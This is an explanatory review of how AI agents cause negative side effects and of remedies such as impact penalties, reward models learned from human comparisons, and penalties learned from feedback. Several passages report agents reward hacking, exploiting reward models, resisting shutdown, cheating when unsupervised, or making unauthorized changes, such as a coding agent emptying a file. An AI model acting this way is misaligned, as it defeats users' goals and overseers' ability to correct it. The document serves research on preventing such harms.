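# Human preference feedback and inverse reward design as remedies for negative side effects

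## Negative side effects and why rewards omit them

In artificial intelligence research, a negative side effect is a harmful change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require and its reward does not penalize. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a household robot or a program that edits files, and a reward is the numerical score that the agent's designer has it maximize. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gives a widely used example in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going straight is faster than going around.

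A designer can subtract points for a side effect, such as breaking the vase, only if they think of it in advance. Two remedies don't require a complete list of forbidden effects. One learns the reward from human judgments of the agent's behavior. The other, inverse reward design, treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants.

### Rewards, features and weights

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields the most reward on average.

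*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. An agent moving around a grid earns 50 points for reaching the goal cell and loses 1 point for each step, and a box stands in its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent could still move it back. The box's position doesn't affect the agent's reward, but a second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points if the box is in a corner.

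A feature is a measured property of a state or of a course of behavior. In the simplest kind of reward function, each feature has a weight, and the reward is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write this as r(ξ; w) = wᵀφ(ξ), where ξ is a course of behavior, φ(ξ) the list of its features and w the list of weights. The grid needs three features: whether the agent reached the goal, how many steps it took, and whether the box ended up in a corner. The specified reward, the one the designer writes down, has the weights 50, −1 and 0. The intended reward, the one that would express what the people in charge want, has the weights 50, −1 and −10. Suppose that the short route takes six steps and the longer one eight:

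| Route | Steps | Box in a corner | Specified reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | yes | 44 | 34 |
| Longer | 8 | no | 42 | 42 |

The short route scores two points more than the alternative under the specified reward but eight points less under the intended reward. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error, on their grids. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden score wherever the two differed. The researchers expected this because neither agent had any way to discover the missing penalty, and a better learner without that information would only find the short route sooner.

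The fault comes from the reward giving the box zero weight. A designer may do this because she does not care where the box ends up or because she never considered the box at all. The agent behaves the same way in both cases.

### Silence as indifference

Amodei and colleagues conclude that, in general, an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. An agent that maximizes such an objective may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task, such as the two points gained in the grid.

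Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives the agent a reward that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, each attribute has a minimum, and all of them draw on limited resources. If the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum in that state. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward does count, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

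In one worked example, a system recommends content to users. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the reward because they are easier to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventual loss occurs with every other pair of attributes the designer might have chosen.

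The result depends on whether the omitted attribute competes for resources with what the reward counts. A vase on a far shelf is in little danger even if the reward gives it zero weight, but the robot would lose time by going around a vase in its path, and the reward does count time. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) relay a further criticism from Neth that the model covers only rewards that drop some attributes entirely, not simplified rewards that respond to all of them. This limitation matters less for the side effects discussed here, because they come from dropped attributes. But Cross and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward that responds to every attribute can still have catastrophic results, so a designer who included every kind of vase would still have to get the weights right.

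Even naming the possible side effects is hard. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot with the box could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every such disruption. Leike and colleagues call explicit lists of constraints labor-intensive and brittle. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that the part of the reward that concerns the task is relatively easy to write, because the designer is building the agent for that task and has thought about it. The rest of the reward has to cover everything else that could happen in the environment, including all the things that should stay as they are. They connect this difficulty with the frame problem, an old problem in artificial intelligence about how to state what an action leaves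 unchanged.

Testing helps only with situations the testers think of. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose makers have checked that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. If its objective is travel time, its best policy is to drive through puddles at full speed, which splashes people on the pavement. The paper also cites an accident in South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. That problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. What counts as harm also differs between users and cultures, so even a thorough list of harms may not suit every household.

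Language-model agents sometimes make unwanted changes while completing a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change the models made with the changes the user had authorized. Unauthorized changes, which are not always harmful, occurred in 15.2% of all runs. They also occurred in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, where a check of the goal alone would have missed them. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before acting. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

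*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured harm more directly and found a wider gap. Leading coding agents completed about 95% of their tasks, but only 37% without the particular harm that each test was designed to detect. In one task, the agent had to append one file to another with a script that would not duplicate the text on a second run, and the agent met this requirement by emptying the source file. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks on which weaker models had already caused harm, so the 37% does not describe everyday use. In both studies, someone had to specify beforehand which changes were permitted or which harm to look for. This is manageable for three office tools or a single folder of files, but much harder for a physical room.

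### Intended effects, side effects and reward hacking

Some tasks require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that breaks a vase while taking the shortest path across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither agent can undo what it did, but the first could have avoided the vase by taking a slightly longer route, while the second had to break the eggs to complete its task. A ban on all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

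Necessity is an imperfect test, though. If every road to the destination has puddles, splashing pedestrians is as unavoidable as breaking eggs for an omelette, but Saisubramanian and colleagues still count it as a side effect, which the user may or may not be willing to accept. The difference seems to be that the passenger never asked for wet pedestrians, while anyone who wants an omelette is asking for broken eggs. Unrequested changes can also be welcome, and Amodei and colleagues remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

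Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its own vision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust in order to collect it again, and a racing boat in a video game that circles for points instead of finishing the race. The robot that broke the vase, by contrast, did deliver the box. Usage varies, and Lindner and colleagues count exploiting a game's loopholes as a side effect. The distinction is still useful in practice because checking whether the job got done can expose a reward hack but not a broken vase.

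In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) define side effects more narrowly, as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" of an agent's actions. The effects are "unmodeled" because they assume the agent's model of the world contains what the task requires but lacks details unrelated to it. "Immediate" means that each effect is tied to one action in one state, so a person can label that action as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful.

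The narrower definition is convenient, but it leaves out some harms. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt and has moved on to something else when the vase breaks two steps later. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that leaves the front door open on its way to the shop, so the wind knocks over a vase inside. Other harms don't occur at a single moment. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, study effects that depend on the history of behavior, not just the latest action. Driving fast through a puddle once may be a nuisance, but a car that does it all day is a bigger problem than any one splash suggests. The broader definition, a harmful change outside both the task and the reward, includes all of these.

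### Protecting what nobody listed

Researchers have tried three main ways to protect things that no one thought to include in the reward: penalizing change in general, learning from people what to avoid, and keeping the agent uncertain about its reward.

A designer can discourage an agent from breaking a vase, without knowing about the vase, by penalizing change in general. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent receives its task reward minus β · d, where d measures how far the present state is from a baseline state and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking into the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to block changes that other people make. In one of their test environments, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer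 can eat it. If the baseline is instead the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues found a combination of baseline and measure that avoids both behaviors. Lindner and colleagues object that such measures still need a way to tell which changes are bad, since a large change can be neutral or even welcome.

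People can supply that notion by comparing, approving or correcting the agent's behavior. From this feedback, the agent can learn either a complete reward model, which scores behavior in place of a written reward, or just a penalty to add to the task reward.

Amodei and colleagues briefly sketched the third approach, in which the agent would have a probability distribution over many reward functions instead of a single one. The distribution would reflect the fact that people have already arranged the places where they live and work more or less to their liking, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. For example, moving an object in an office to an arbitrary new spot seldom improves the office. An agent that judged its actions by such a distribution would have an incentive to avoid large effects on its surroundings, even if its designer had not listed the objects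 it should protect, such as vases.

The argument holds only on average, and it is weaker where the existing state of affairs is bad. An optimizing agent's side effects are also not random, but if Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are right, this strengthens the case for caution, because competition for resources pushes down the attributes that the reward omits. Amodei and colleagues noted that it is hard to choose the baseline for measuring changes, a problem that impact penalties share, and suggested using a conservative policy already known to be reliable. They left open how an agent should get the right probabilities. A year later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inferring them from the specified reward, treating it as evidence of what its designer wanted in the environment she had in mind.

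## Why a reward learned from human judgments might penalize side effects automatically

A designer who forgets about the vase gives it zero weight in the reward. A person comparing two runs of the robot can see that the vase broke in one of them and will prefer the other, even if she hadn't thought about vases beforehand. A reward learned from many such preferences can include a penalty for breaking vases that nobody wrote down.

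### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them a written reward. Their method runs three processes at the same time. The agent learns to maximize the reward predicted by a neural network, the reward model. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior and marks one as better, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The system trains the reward model to fit the judgments collected so far, and the agent continues training on the updated scores.

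The reward model scores each step, and a clip's total R is the sum of the scores of its steps. The chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends on the difference between the two totals:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the totals are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, and that chance approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The difference between two players' chess ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. Training changes the scores until the predicted chances match the judges' choices as closely as possible.

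The contractors who judged the clips took three to five seconds per comparison on average. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' actual rewards. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour. It is unclear how to write a reward for a backflip, but people can recognize a good one when they see it. They may also be able to recognize that a robot has left a room in good order without being able to define what that means.

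### The price of a vase

Suppose that judges compare clips of a robot crossing a room, and that the two clips in a pair are alike except that the vase breaks in one of them. If the judges choose the intact clip in 90% of these pairs, the reward model fits their choices best when it also predicts 90%. Solving the formula for the difference gives:

R(intact) − R(broken) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

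The agent now loses 2.2 points if it breaks the vase. Suppose also that each step saved is worth 0.5 points, the value the model would learn if, about 62% of the time, judges chose a robot that was one step ahead. A shortcut through the vase that saves three steps gains 1.5 points and loses 2.2, so the agent goes around. A shortcut that saves six steps gains 3 points, so the agent breaks the vase. The agent will still cause a penalized side effect if it gains more than the penalty by doing so.

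| Judges choosing the intact clip | Learned penalty | Smallest saving for which the agent breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 1 step |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2 steps |
| 90% | 2.2 | 5 steps |
| 99% | 4.6 | 10 steps |

The percentages measure how consistently judges choose the clip without damage, not how much the damage matters to them. A mild preference that everyone shares therefore produces a large penalty. If judges nearly always choose the clip without damage, whether the robot in the other clip breaks a vase or starts a fire, the two harms receive similar penalties unless some pairs compare a broken vase directly with a fire.

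The size of the penalty also depends on how the model accounts for judges' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, because people make errors even when the right choice is obvious. Under that assumption, a 90% preference for the intact clip corresponds to a penalty of ln 17, or about 2.8. If a step is still worth 0.5 points, the agent no longer takes the shortcut that saves five steps, but it does take the one that saves six.

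With the original penalty of 2.2, the formula predicts that 69% of judges would choose the six-step shortcut even though it breaks the vase. If this prediction is right, the agent is doing what most of them want. But the judges may never have faced that choice, because the model can make this prediction by adding values from separate comparisons. The agent also takes the higher-scoring route every time, so the 31% who would have spared the vase have no effect on its behavior.

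### The claim that reward modeling removes side effects

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a research program based on this method. They list side effects among the "design specification problems", in which the agent's incentives differ from what the user intended. Other examples are an agent that prevents people from switching it off and one that cheats when nobody is supervising it. They aim to solve all these problems at once by learning the correct reward function, which either lacks the unwanted incentives or punishes the behavior they lead to.

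The first of the program's two assumptions is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning systems have already learned concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. "Needless damage" could be another such concept.

The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Someone who couldn't program a robot arm can still inspect the room afterwards. The paper supports this assumption by comparing evaluation to checking the answer to a hard mathematical problem. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time, while checking a proposed trip is quick. The comparison is less convincing for side effects, because the person checking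 a trip knows exactly what to check, while someone inspecting a room for damage has no complete list of what might be wrong.

The paper also gives a short existence proof. A history is the sequence of an agent's actions and observations. H is the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids every specification problem. If H is not empty, there is a reward function for which every optimal policy produces histories in H. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in H.

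The proof shows that a reward function can express the wish to avoid side effects, but not that human feedback will lead to such a function. Constructing the reward in the proof requires knowing which histories belong to H, and the designer doesn't know this. The argument applies equally to rewards written by hand. In the box-pushing grid, the intended reward with its 10-point penalty existed, but the agent never received it.

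The proof also leaves out chance. If H excludes every run with a broken vase, and the floor is so slippery that the robot sometimes breaks the vase whatever it does, no reward can keep all its behavior in H.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the right reward function can exist without the reward model learning it. In practice, they write, the model needs enough capacity to represent the function, must be able to learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and must generalize correctly. The trained agent's behavior must also come close enough to H. They stress that success is not guaranteed.

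### What the argument requires

For human judgments to produce an effective penalty that nobody listed, six premises have to hold:

1. The side effect occurs in the behavior that people judge.
2. The judge sees it and recognizes it as damage.
3. The judge weighs it correctly against success at the task.
4. The reward model can represent the penalty.
5. The reward model generalizes the penalty correctly to new situations.
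6. The agent optimizes the learned reward faithfully.

Human feedback is now a standard part of training language models. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) name two similar assumptions behind this use, which they call strong: human raters must recognize good performance, and reward models must faithfully represent the raters' preferences.

Human judgments contain no direct information about damage that never occurred in the clips or that the judge missed, and a penalty learned in one setting may not carry over to another. The argument can fail even when the damage happens in plain view and the agent later works in familiar surroundings.

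### How judges weigh visible damage

A judge can see the vase break and still ignore it when choosing between clips. Suppose half of the judges choose the clip with the intact vase 90% of the time, as before, while the other half care only whether the robot crossed the room. When both robots arrive at the same time, this second group chooses at random. The intact vase then wins 70% of all choices, the learned penalty for breaking it falls from 2.2 to 0.85, and the agent breaks the vase to save two steps, although none of the judges preferred a broken vase.

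Instructions to judges can have a similar effect. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge the one-legged robot first by its movement to the right, and to use its height only to break ties. This did no harm in a simulation where the robot only had to move. In a furnished room, though, a judge following such a rule would consider the vase only when both robots had moved equally far. If judges regularly prefer a robot that is one step ahead and has broken the vase, the reward model will tend to assign more reward to a single step than to an intact vase, and the robot will gain reward by breaking the vase for almost any shortcut.

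Broader instructions give judges more room to penalize side effects. The same guide asked contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen", and they could count an intact vase as a better thing. A designer can ask judges to mark down needless damage without naming each kind. Without such a request, judges may check only whether the agent completed its task. They would then approve the 12.8% of successful runs in *Task Success Is Not Enough* that included an unauthorized change.

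*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on how people weigh such harms. It studies situations in which a computer agent has already caused harm and must choose a plan for dealing with it. In a first study, 20 people with programming skills compared pairs of written plans and explained their choices in their own words. The researchers identified eight qualities in these explanations, including whether a plan avoided creating new harms. One participant disliked a plan to restart a data pipeline because it could disconnect people using the server. Feedback can penalize unlisted harms like this one automatically only if judges notice them.

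In the main study, 230 people compared 1,130 pairs of plans. They scored every plan on the eight qualities, using a five-point scale, and chose the plan they would want the agent to carry out. Li and colleagues then estimated how much each quality affected the choice when the others stayed the same. An extra point for speed raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29%, and an extra point for focus by about 28%. An extra point for avoiding side harms raised the odds by only 9%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.357). An extra point for dealing thoroughly with the problem and all the harm it had caused lowered the odds by about 27%.

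These figures suggest that people may notice side harms and still choose mainly by speed and focus, but they don't establish it. Given the standard error, the effect of the side-harm rating could be anything from a 9% decrease to a 32% increase in the odds, a range that includes the effect of speed. The wording of the question may also have weakened the result. It asked whether a plan caused any side harms but defined the scale as how well the plan avoided them, so some raters may have given high scores to harmful plans. The definition of focus also covered overreach and unnecessary changes, so some of the raters' concern about side effects may appear under focus, which did influence their choices.

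The setting also limits the comparison with the vase. The raters read plans instead of watching behavior, and the harm had already happened, which gave them a reason to value speed. The raters also disagreed a great deal. On the pairs that two people rated, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to choose the best of ten candidate plans for each of 50 computer tasks. In an estimated 67% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting behavior to that of the same agent without the reward model. The judgments clearly carried useful information about what people want. But a reward model fitted to such choices also reproduces how much weight the raters gave to each consideration, and the test measured which behavior people preferred, not how many new harms the agent caused.

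Developers also use language models as judges because they cost less than people. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 runs in which agents carried out tasks on websites, and recorded whether each run succeeded and whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could lead to side effects. The researchers then asked language models the same questions and scored their answers against the experts' using F1, which is high only when a judge finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The best F1 was 76% for success and 21% for side effects. GPT-4o, the best judge of success, caught 92% of the runs that the experts had flagged for side effects, but about twelve of every thirteen runs it flagged were false alarms, so a reward built on its labels would mostly punish harmless behavior.

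These scores come from models released by early 2025, and they measure whether a judge recognizes side effects, not how it weighs them against success. The models that Lù and colleagues tested worked from a list of actions and the final page, so they may have lacked some of the evidence the experts had. Even so, the models judged success much more accurately than side effects from the same record.

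### What the reward model can represent

A reward model can penalize a broken vase only if its input distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one. Suppose the model is a weighted sum of two features, the number of steps and whether the robot arrived. Two clips that differ only in the vase then have identical features, so the formula predicts a 50% split even if every judge chooses the clip with the intact vase. The designer therefore still has to list what matters, in the form of features.

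In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model the game's images instead of hand-coded features. The model received four successive frames at a time, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. This removes the need for a list of features, but the input still limits what the model can penalize. A crack in a vase may be too small to show up at that resolution. Four frames also don't show what the agent did an hour earlier, so the model could not penalize a car more for its hundredth splash of the day than for its first. Christiano and colleagues note that a network that takes the whole sequence of observations as input could account for such histories.

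Adding up scores imposes another limit, because the agent will accept any finite penalty in exchange for a large enough gain. Some people would never accept a broken vase in exchange for a quicker delivery. The reward model can reproduce their preference only if the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the most the agent could gain by delivering faster. Comparisons between clips that differ only in whether the vase breaks don't show how large the penalty must be. If judges always choose the clip with the intact vase, a larger penalty always fits their choices better, so the learned value depends on technical settings that limit extreme scores.

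In theory, a reward model's capacity need not stop it from learning the correct reward. Leike and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data of the right kind, even a lookup table with a value for every situation could represent that reward. Large neural networks are probably limited more by the information in their input and the choice of comparisons than by their size.

### What the agent does with the reward

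Even a correct penalty has no effect if the agent fails to learn from it. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap, meaning that the agent behaves as if it had a different reward from the one it received. For instance, it may explore too little to discover the route around the vase. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that agents had trouble learning to overtake because random moves rarely take them past another car. Human judges helped by preferring any progress towards overtaking. They could likewise help the robot by preferring clips in which it steers even slightly wider of the vase.

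A more effective agent poses the opposite risk because it is better at finding behavior that the reward model scores too highly. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who stopped updating a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues say this kind of exploitation may be the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

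The problem also appeared in Pong, a table-tennis game, when Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the beginning of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal, so the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. Judges who keep comparing new clips during training can mark down such behavior as it appears. If the robot finds a way of breaking the vase that the reward model scores as harmless, a judge who sees it can correct the score, but only while judges are still giving feedback.

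Better optimization cannot correct how the judges weighted side effects. If half of them ignored the vase and the learned penalty for breaking it is 0.85, an agent that optimizes the reward perfectly will still break the vase whenever doing so saves at least two steps.

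## Learning a separate side-effect penalty from feedback

A reward model trained on clip comparisons learns about both the task and side effects from the same judgments. If the judges care mostly about speed, the agent will prioritize speed too. Another approach keeps the designer's task reward, which is the easier part to get right, and uses human feedback only to learn a penalty for side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, point out that a separate penalty leaves the task reward intact when the agent learns something new about harm. Users can also see more easily how much task performance they are giving up to avoid side effects.

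### Adding a penalty to the task reward

Anand and Saisubramanian have the agent optimize a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = θ₁R_T(s, a) + θ₂R̂_N(s, a)

R_T(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and R̂_N(s, a) is the penalty learned from feedback. The designer fixes the weights θ₁ and θ₂, which are both 1 in the experiments. The penalty is 0 for an action without side effects, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. The experiments express both the task reward and the penalty as costs, so the agent minimizes their weighted sum.

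In the vase simulation, each move has a cost of 1. Breaking a vase is a mild side effect on a carpet and a severe one on a hard floor. If every move succeeded, the agent would walk up to nine extra steps to avoid breaking a vase on a hard floor, but only up to four on a carpet.

Unlike a penalty fitted to comparisons, a penalty fitted to severity categories can reflect how bad a person says the damage is. But the designer has to decide how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid breaking a vase. With three categories, a house fire also gets a penalty of 10, although the method allows for more categories.

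### Deciding where and how to ask

Nobody can label every action in every state, so the agent has a limited budget for questions. It begins by labeling all actions as safe and then repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. It groups states with similar features into clusters, such as bare floor, vases on carpet and vases on hard floor.
2. It picks states to ask about, at least one from each cluster. Clusters where the last answers differed most from its predictions get more questions.
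3. It picks a form of feedback, such as approval or correction, and asks the person for it.
4. It trains a classifier on the answers and predicts how severe the side effects of every action are, including actions that nobody has judged.

The agent then plans again with the learned penalty. It measures how far the person's labels differ from its predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p stands for the labels and q for the predictions. If a person calls an action severe, that label contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, when the agent had given it a 10% chance, and about 0.1 when the agent had given it a 90% chance.

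The agent chooses a form of feedback based on how likely the person is to answer in it, how much effort it takes and how informative it has been. A bonus for rarely used forms keeps the agent from settling on one too early. Anand and Saisubramanian write that the agent maximizes information gain, but their formula divides by the quantity they call information gain, so a higher value lowers a form's score. That quantity compares the person's labels with the agent's predictions after training. A low value could mean that the agent has learned well from that form, which would make the division reasonable.

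### What each form of feedback reveals about a vase

The agent converts every answer into labels for particular actions, and some of these conversions assume more than the person meant.

| Form | What the person does | What the agent infers | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects a proposed action, such as walking into the vase | A rejected action is severe | A vase broken on a carpet counts as severe |
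| Correction | Watches the robot and replaces a bad action with an acceptable one | Every other action in that state is severe | Passing the vase safely on the other side counts as severe |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions in the same state | The chosen action is harmless and the other is severe | If both actions break a vase, one of them counts as harmless |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The robot's planned action is severe if it differs | A different path across an empty floor counts as severe |

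People can also indicate how severe a side effect is when they approve or correct an action, which removes the error in the first row. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that without this information, an agent that learned from strict approval did worse when it couldn't avoid all side effects, because it had no way to choose the lesser harm. They also note that people may struggle to judge one action in isolation, that corrections require constant supervision, and that demonstrations provide no information about places the demonstrator never went.

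When Anand and Saisubramanian compared forms of feedback used one at a time, corrections reduced side effects with the fewest answers. Approval needed more answers, and ranking was less effective unless the agent combined it with corrections. When the agent used both demonstrations and corrections, it did better with demonstrations first in a box-pushing simulation but with corrections first in the vase simulation.

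*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave fewer possible rewards than demonstrations or corrections do, which seems to conflict with the poor result for ranking. But the proof covers comparisons between any two courses of behavior, whatever their starting points, and is based on everything each form of feedback could reveal. Anand and Saisubramanian's agent compares two actions in a single state, has a small feedback budget, and loses part of each answer by turning a relative judgment into two absolute labels.

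### Results in four simulations

Anand and Saisubramanian tested their method on a robot crossing a city, the robot among vases, a robot pushing a box, and the Atari game Freeway. In the city, driving over grass is a mild side effect, and driving over grass with puddles is a severe one. The box does damage in hazard zones unless the robot takes one extra action to wrap it. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, and a collision counts as a severe side effect.

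They compared the method with an agent that ignored side effects and one that knew all the penalties. Another baseline, reward inference, chose the form of feedback by estimating how reliably the person gave each one. Three simpler baselines always asked for the cheapest form, always asked for the form the person was most likely to provide, or asked about random states. Plots of the side-effect penalties show the new method doing about as well as these alternatives or better. The average costs of completing the task, over 100 trials, were as follows:

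| Simulation | Ignores side effects | Reward inference | Adaptive feedback selection | Knows all penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 36.1 | 40.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vases | 36.0 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box | 39.8 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Freeway | 61,661 | 71,717 | 1,727 | 3,760 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method does not substantially affect task performance. That is hard to reconcile with the vase simulation, where the task cost was 75% higher than for the agent that ignored side effects. The increase was 36% in the city simulation and 16% in the box simulation. In the vase simulation, the task cost was also higher than for the agent with full knowledge, perhaps because the learning agent avoided harmless actions it had mislabeled as severe. But the latter's average has a standard error of 6.7, so the difference could be due to chance. In Freeway, the cost fell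 sharply because a collision sends the chicken back, so avoiding cars helps complete the task as well as prevent side effects.

The agent's features also helped it considerably. In the vase simulation, the classifier's only inputs were whether a vase was present and whether the floor had a carpet, so the agent had to learn that breaking a vase was bad but not how to recognize one. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the features in a similar box-pushing task, the agent learned less well because it received contradictory labels for what looked like the same action.

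### Limiting the loss in task performance

The weighted sum requires deciding how many extra steps it is worth taking to save a vase. An earlier method, from *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), avoids this by ranking the objectives. The agent first works out how well it can do the task, then minimizes side effects without losing more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack. Time and the cost of cleaning a rug can then stay in different units.

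Suppose the shortest route takes six steps and breaks a vase, while the shortest harmless route takes eight. With a slack of two steps, the robot goes around the vase. With a slack of one, it breaks the vase, however valuable the vase is. With a slack of ten, it takes ten extra steps to prevent even a trivial harm. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the agent uses all the slack available, even when the last part of it prevents very little damage.

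Once the agent knows which actions cause side effects, it can easily compute the smallest slack that prevents them all. It solves the task once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, then takes the difference, which is two steps in the example. If the task can't be solved without the harmful actions, no amount of slack is enough, and the user has to choose a value. In their experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost in such cases, because the computed slack was usually within 15% when the agent could avoid the harm. They restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

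### Two defaults for unlabeled actions

However an agent weighs the penalty, it needs a default for actions nobody has labeled. Anand and Saisubramanian's agent assumes they are safe. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed the opposite default in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). Their agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it has not been told about. It treats the unknown features as forbidden until it gets permission to change them.

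Suppose a robot can cross a room in six steps over a rug or ten steps around it. The owner either doesn't mind tracks on the rug or minds them as much as ten extra steps.

| Owner's attitude | Assume the rug is free to use | Assume the rug is off limits | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind | 6 | 10 | 6 + cost of asking |
| Minds | 16 | 10 | 10 + cost of asking |

If dirtying the rug is counted as extra steps, a wrong choice adds six steps under the permissive default and four under the cautious one. When there is a 40% chance that the owner minds, both defaults average ten steps. Asking first averages 7.6 steps plus the question itself, so a question that takes one step is worthwhile. At a 5% chance, the permissive default averages 6.5 steps and asking averages 7.2, including the question, so the robot would do better to cross the rug without asking. But if dirtying the rug were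 as bad as 1,000 extra steps, the cautious default would be better than the permissive one as soon as the chance exceeded 0.4%.

The comparison changes when the robot repeats the crossing. Over 20 crossings, a cautious robot that never asks wastes 80 steps if the owner doesn't mind. A permissive robot may dirty the rug only once if the owner notices and corrects the robot, but otherwise it will dirty the rug every time. The permissive default therefore suits damage that people notice quickly and can tolerate once.

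Zhang and colleagues designed an agent that loses less by being cautious because it chooses its questions carefully. The agent ignores features that it would never have a reason to change, such as a door that lies on no useful route. It then picks the question about the remaining features with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by asking that question instead of the best alternative.

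Suppose the robot can also take an eight-step route through a closed door and may ask about either the rug or the door, but not both. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the rug is off limits and the door was available. It then walks ten steps instead of eight, a regret of two. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off limits and the rug was available. It then walks ten steps instead of six, a regret of four. The robot should ask about the rug because that question has the smaller worst-case regret.

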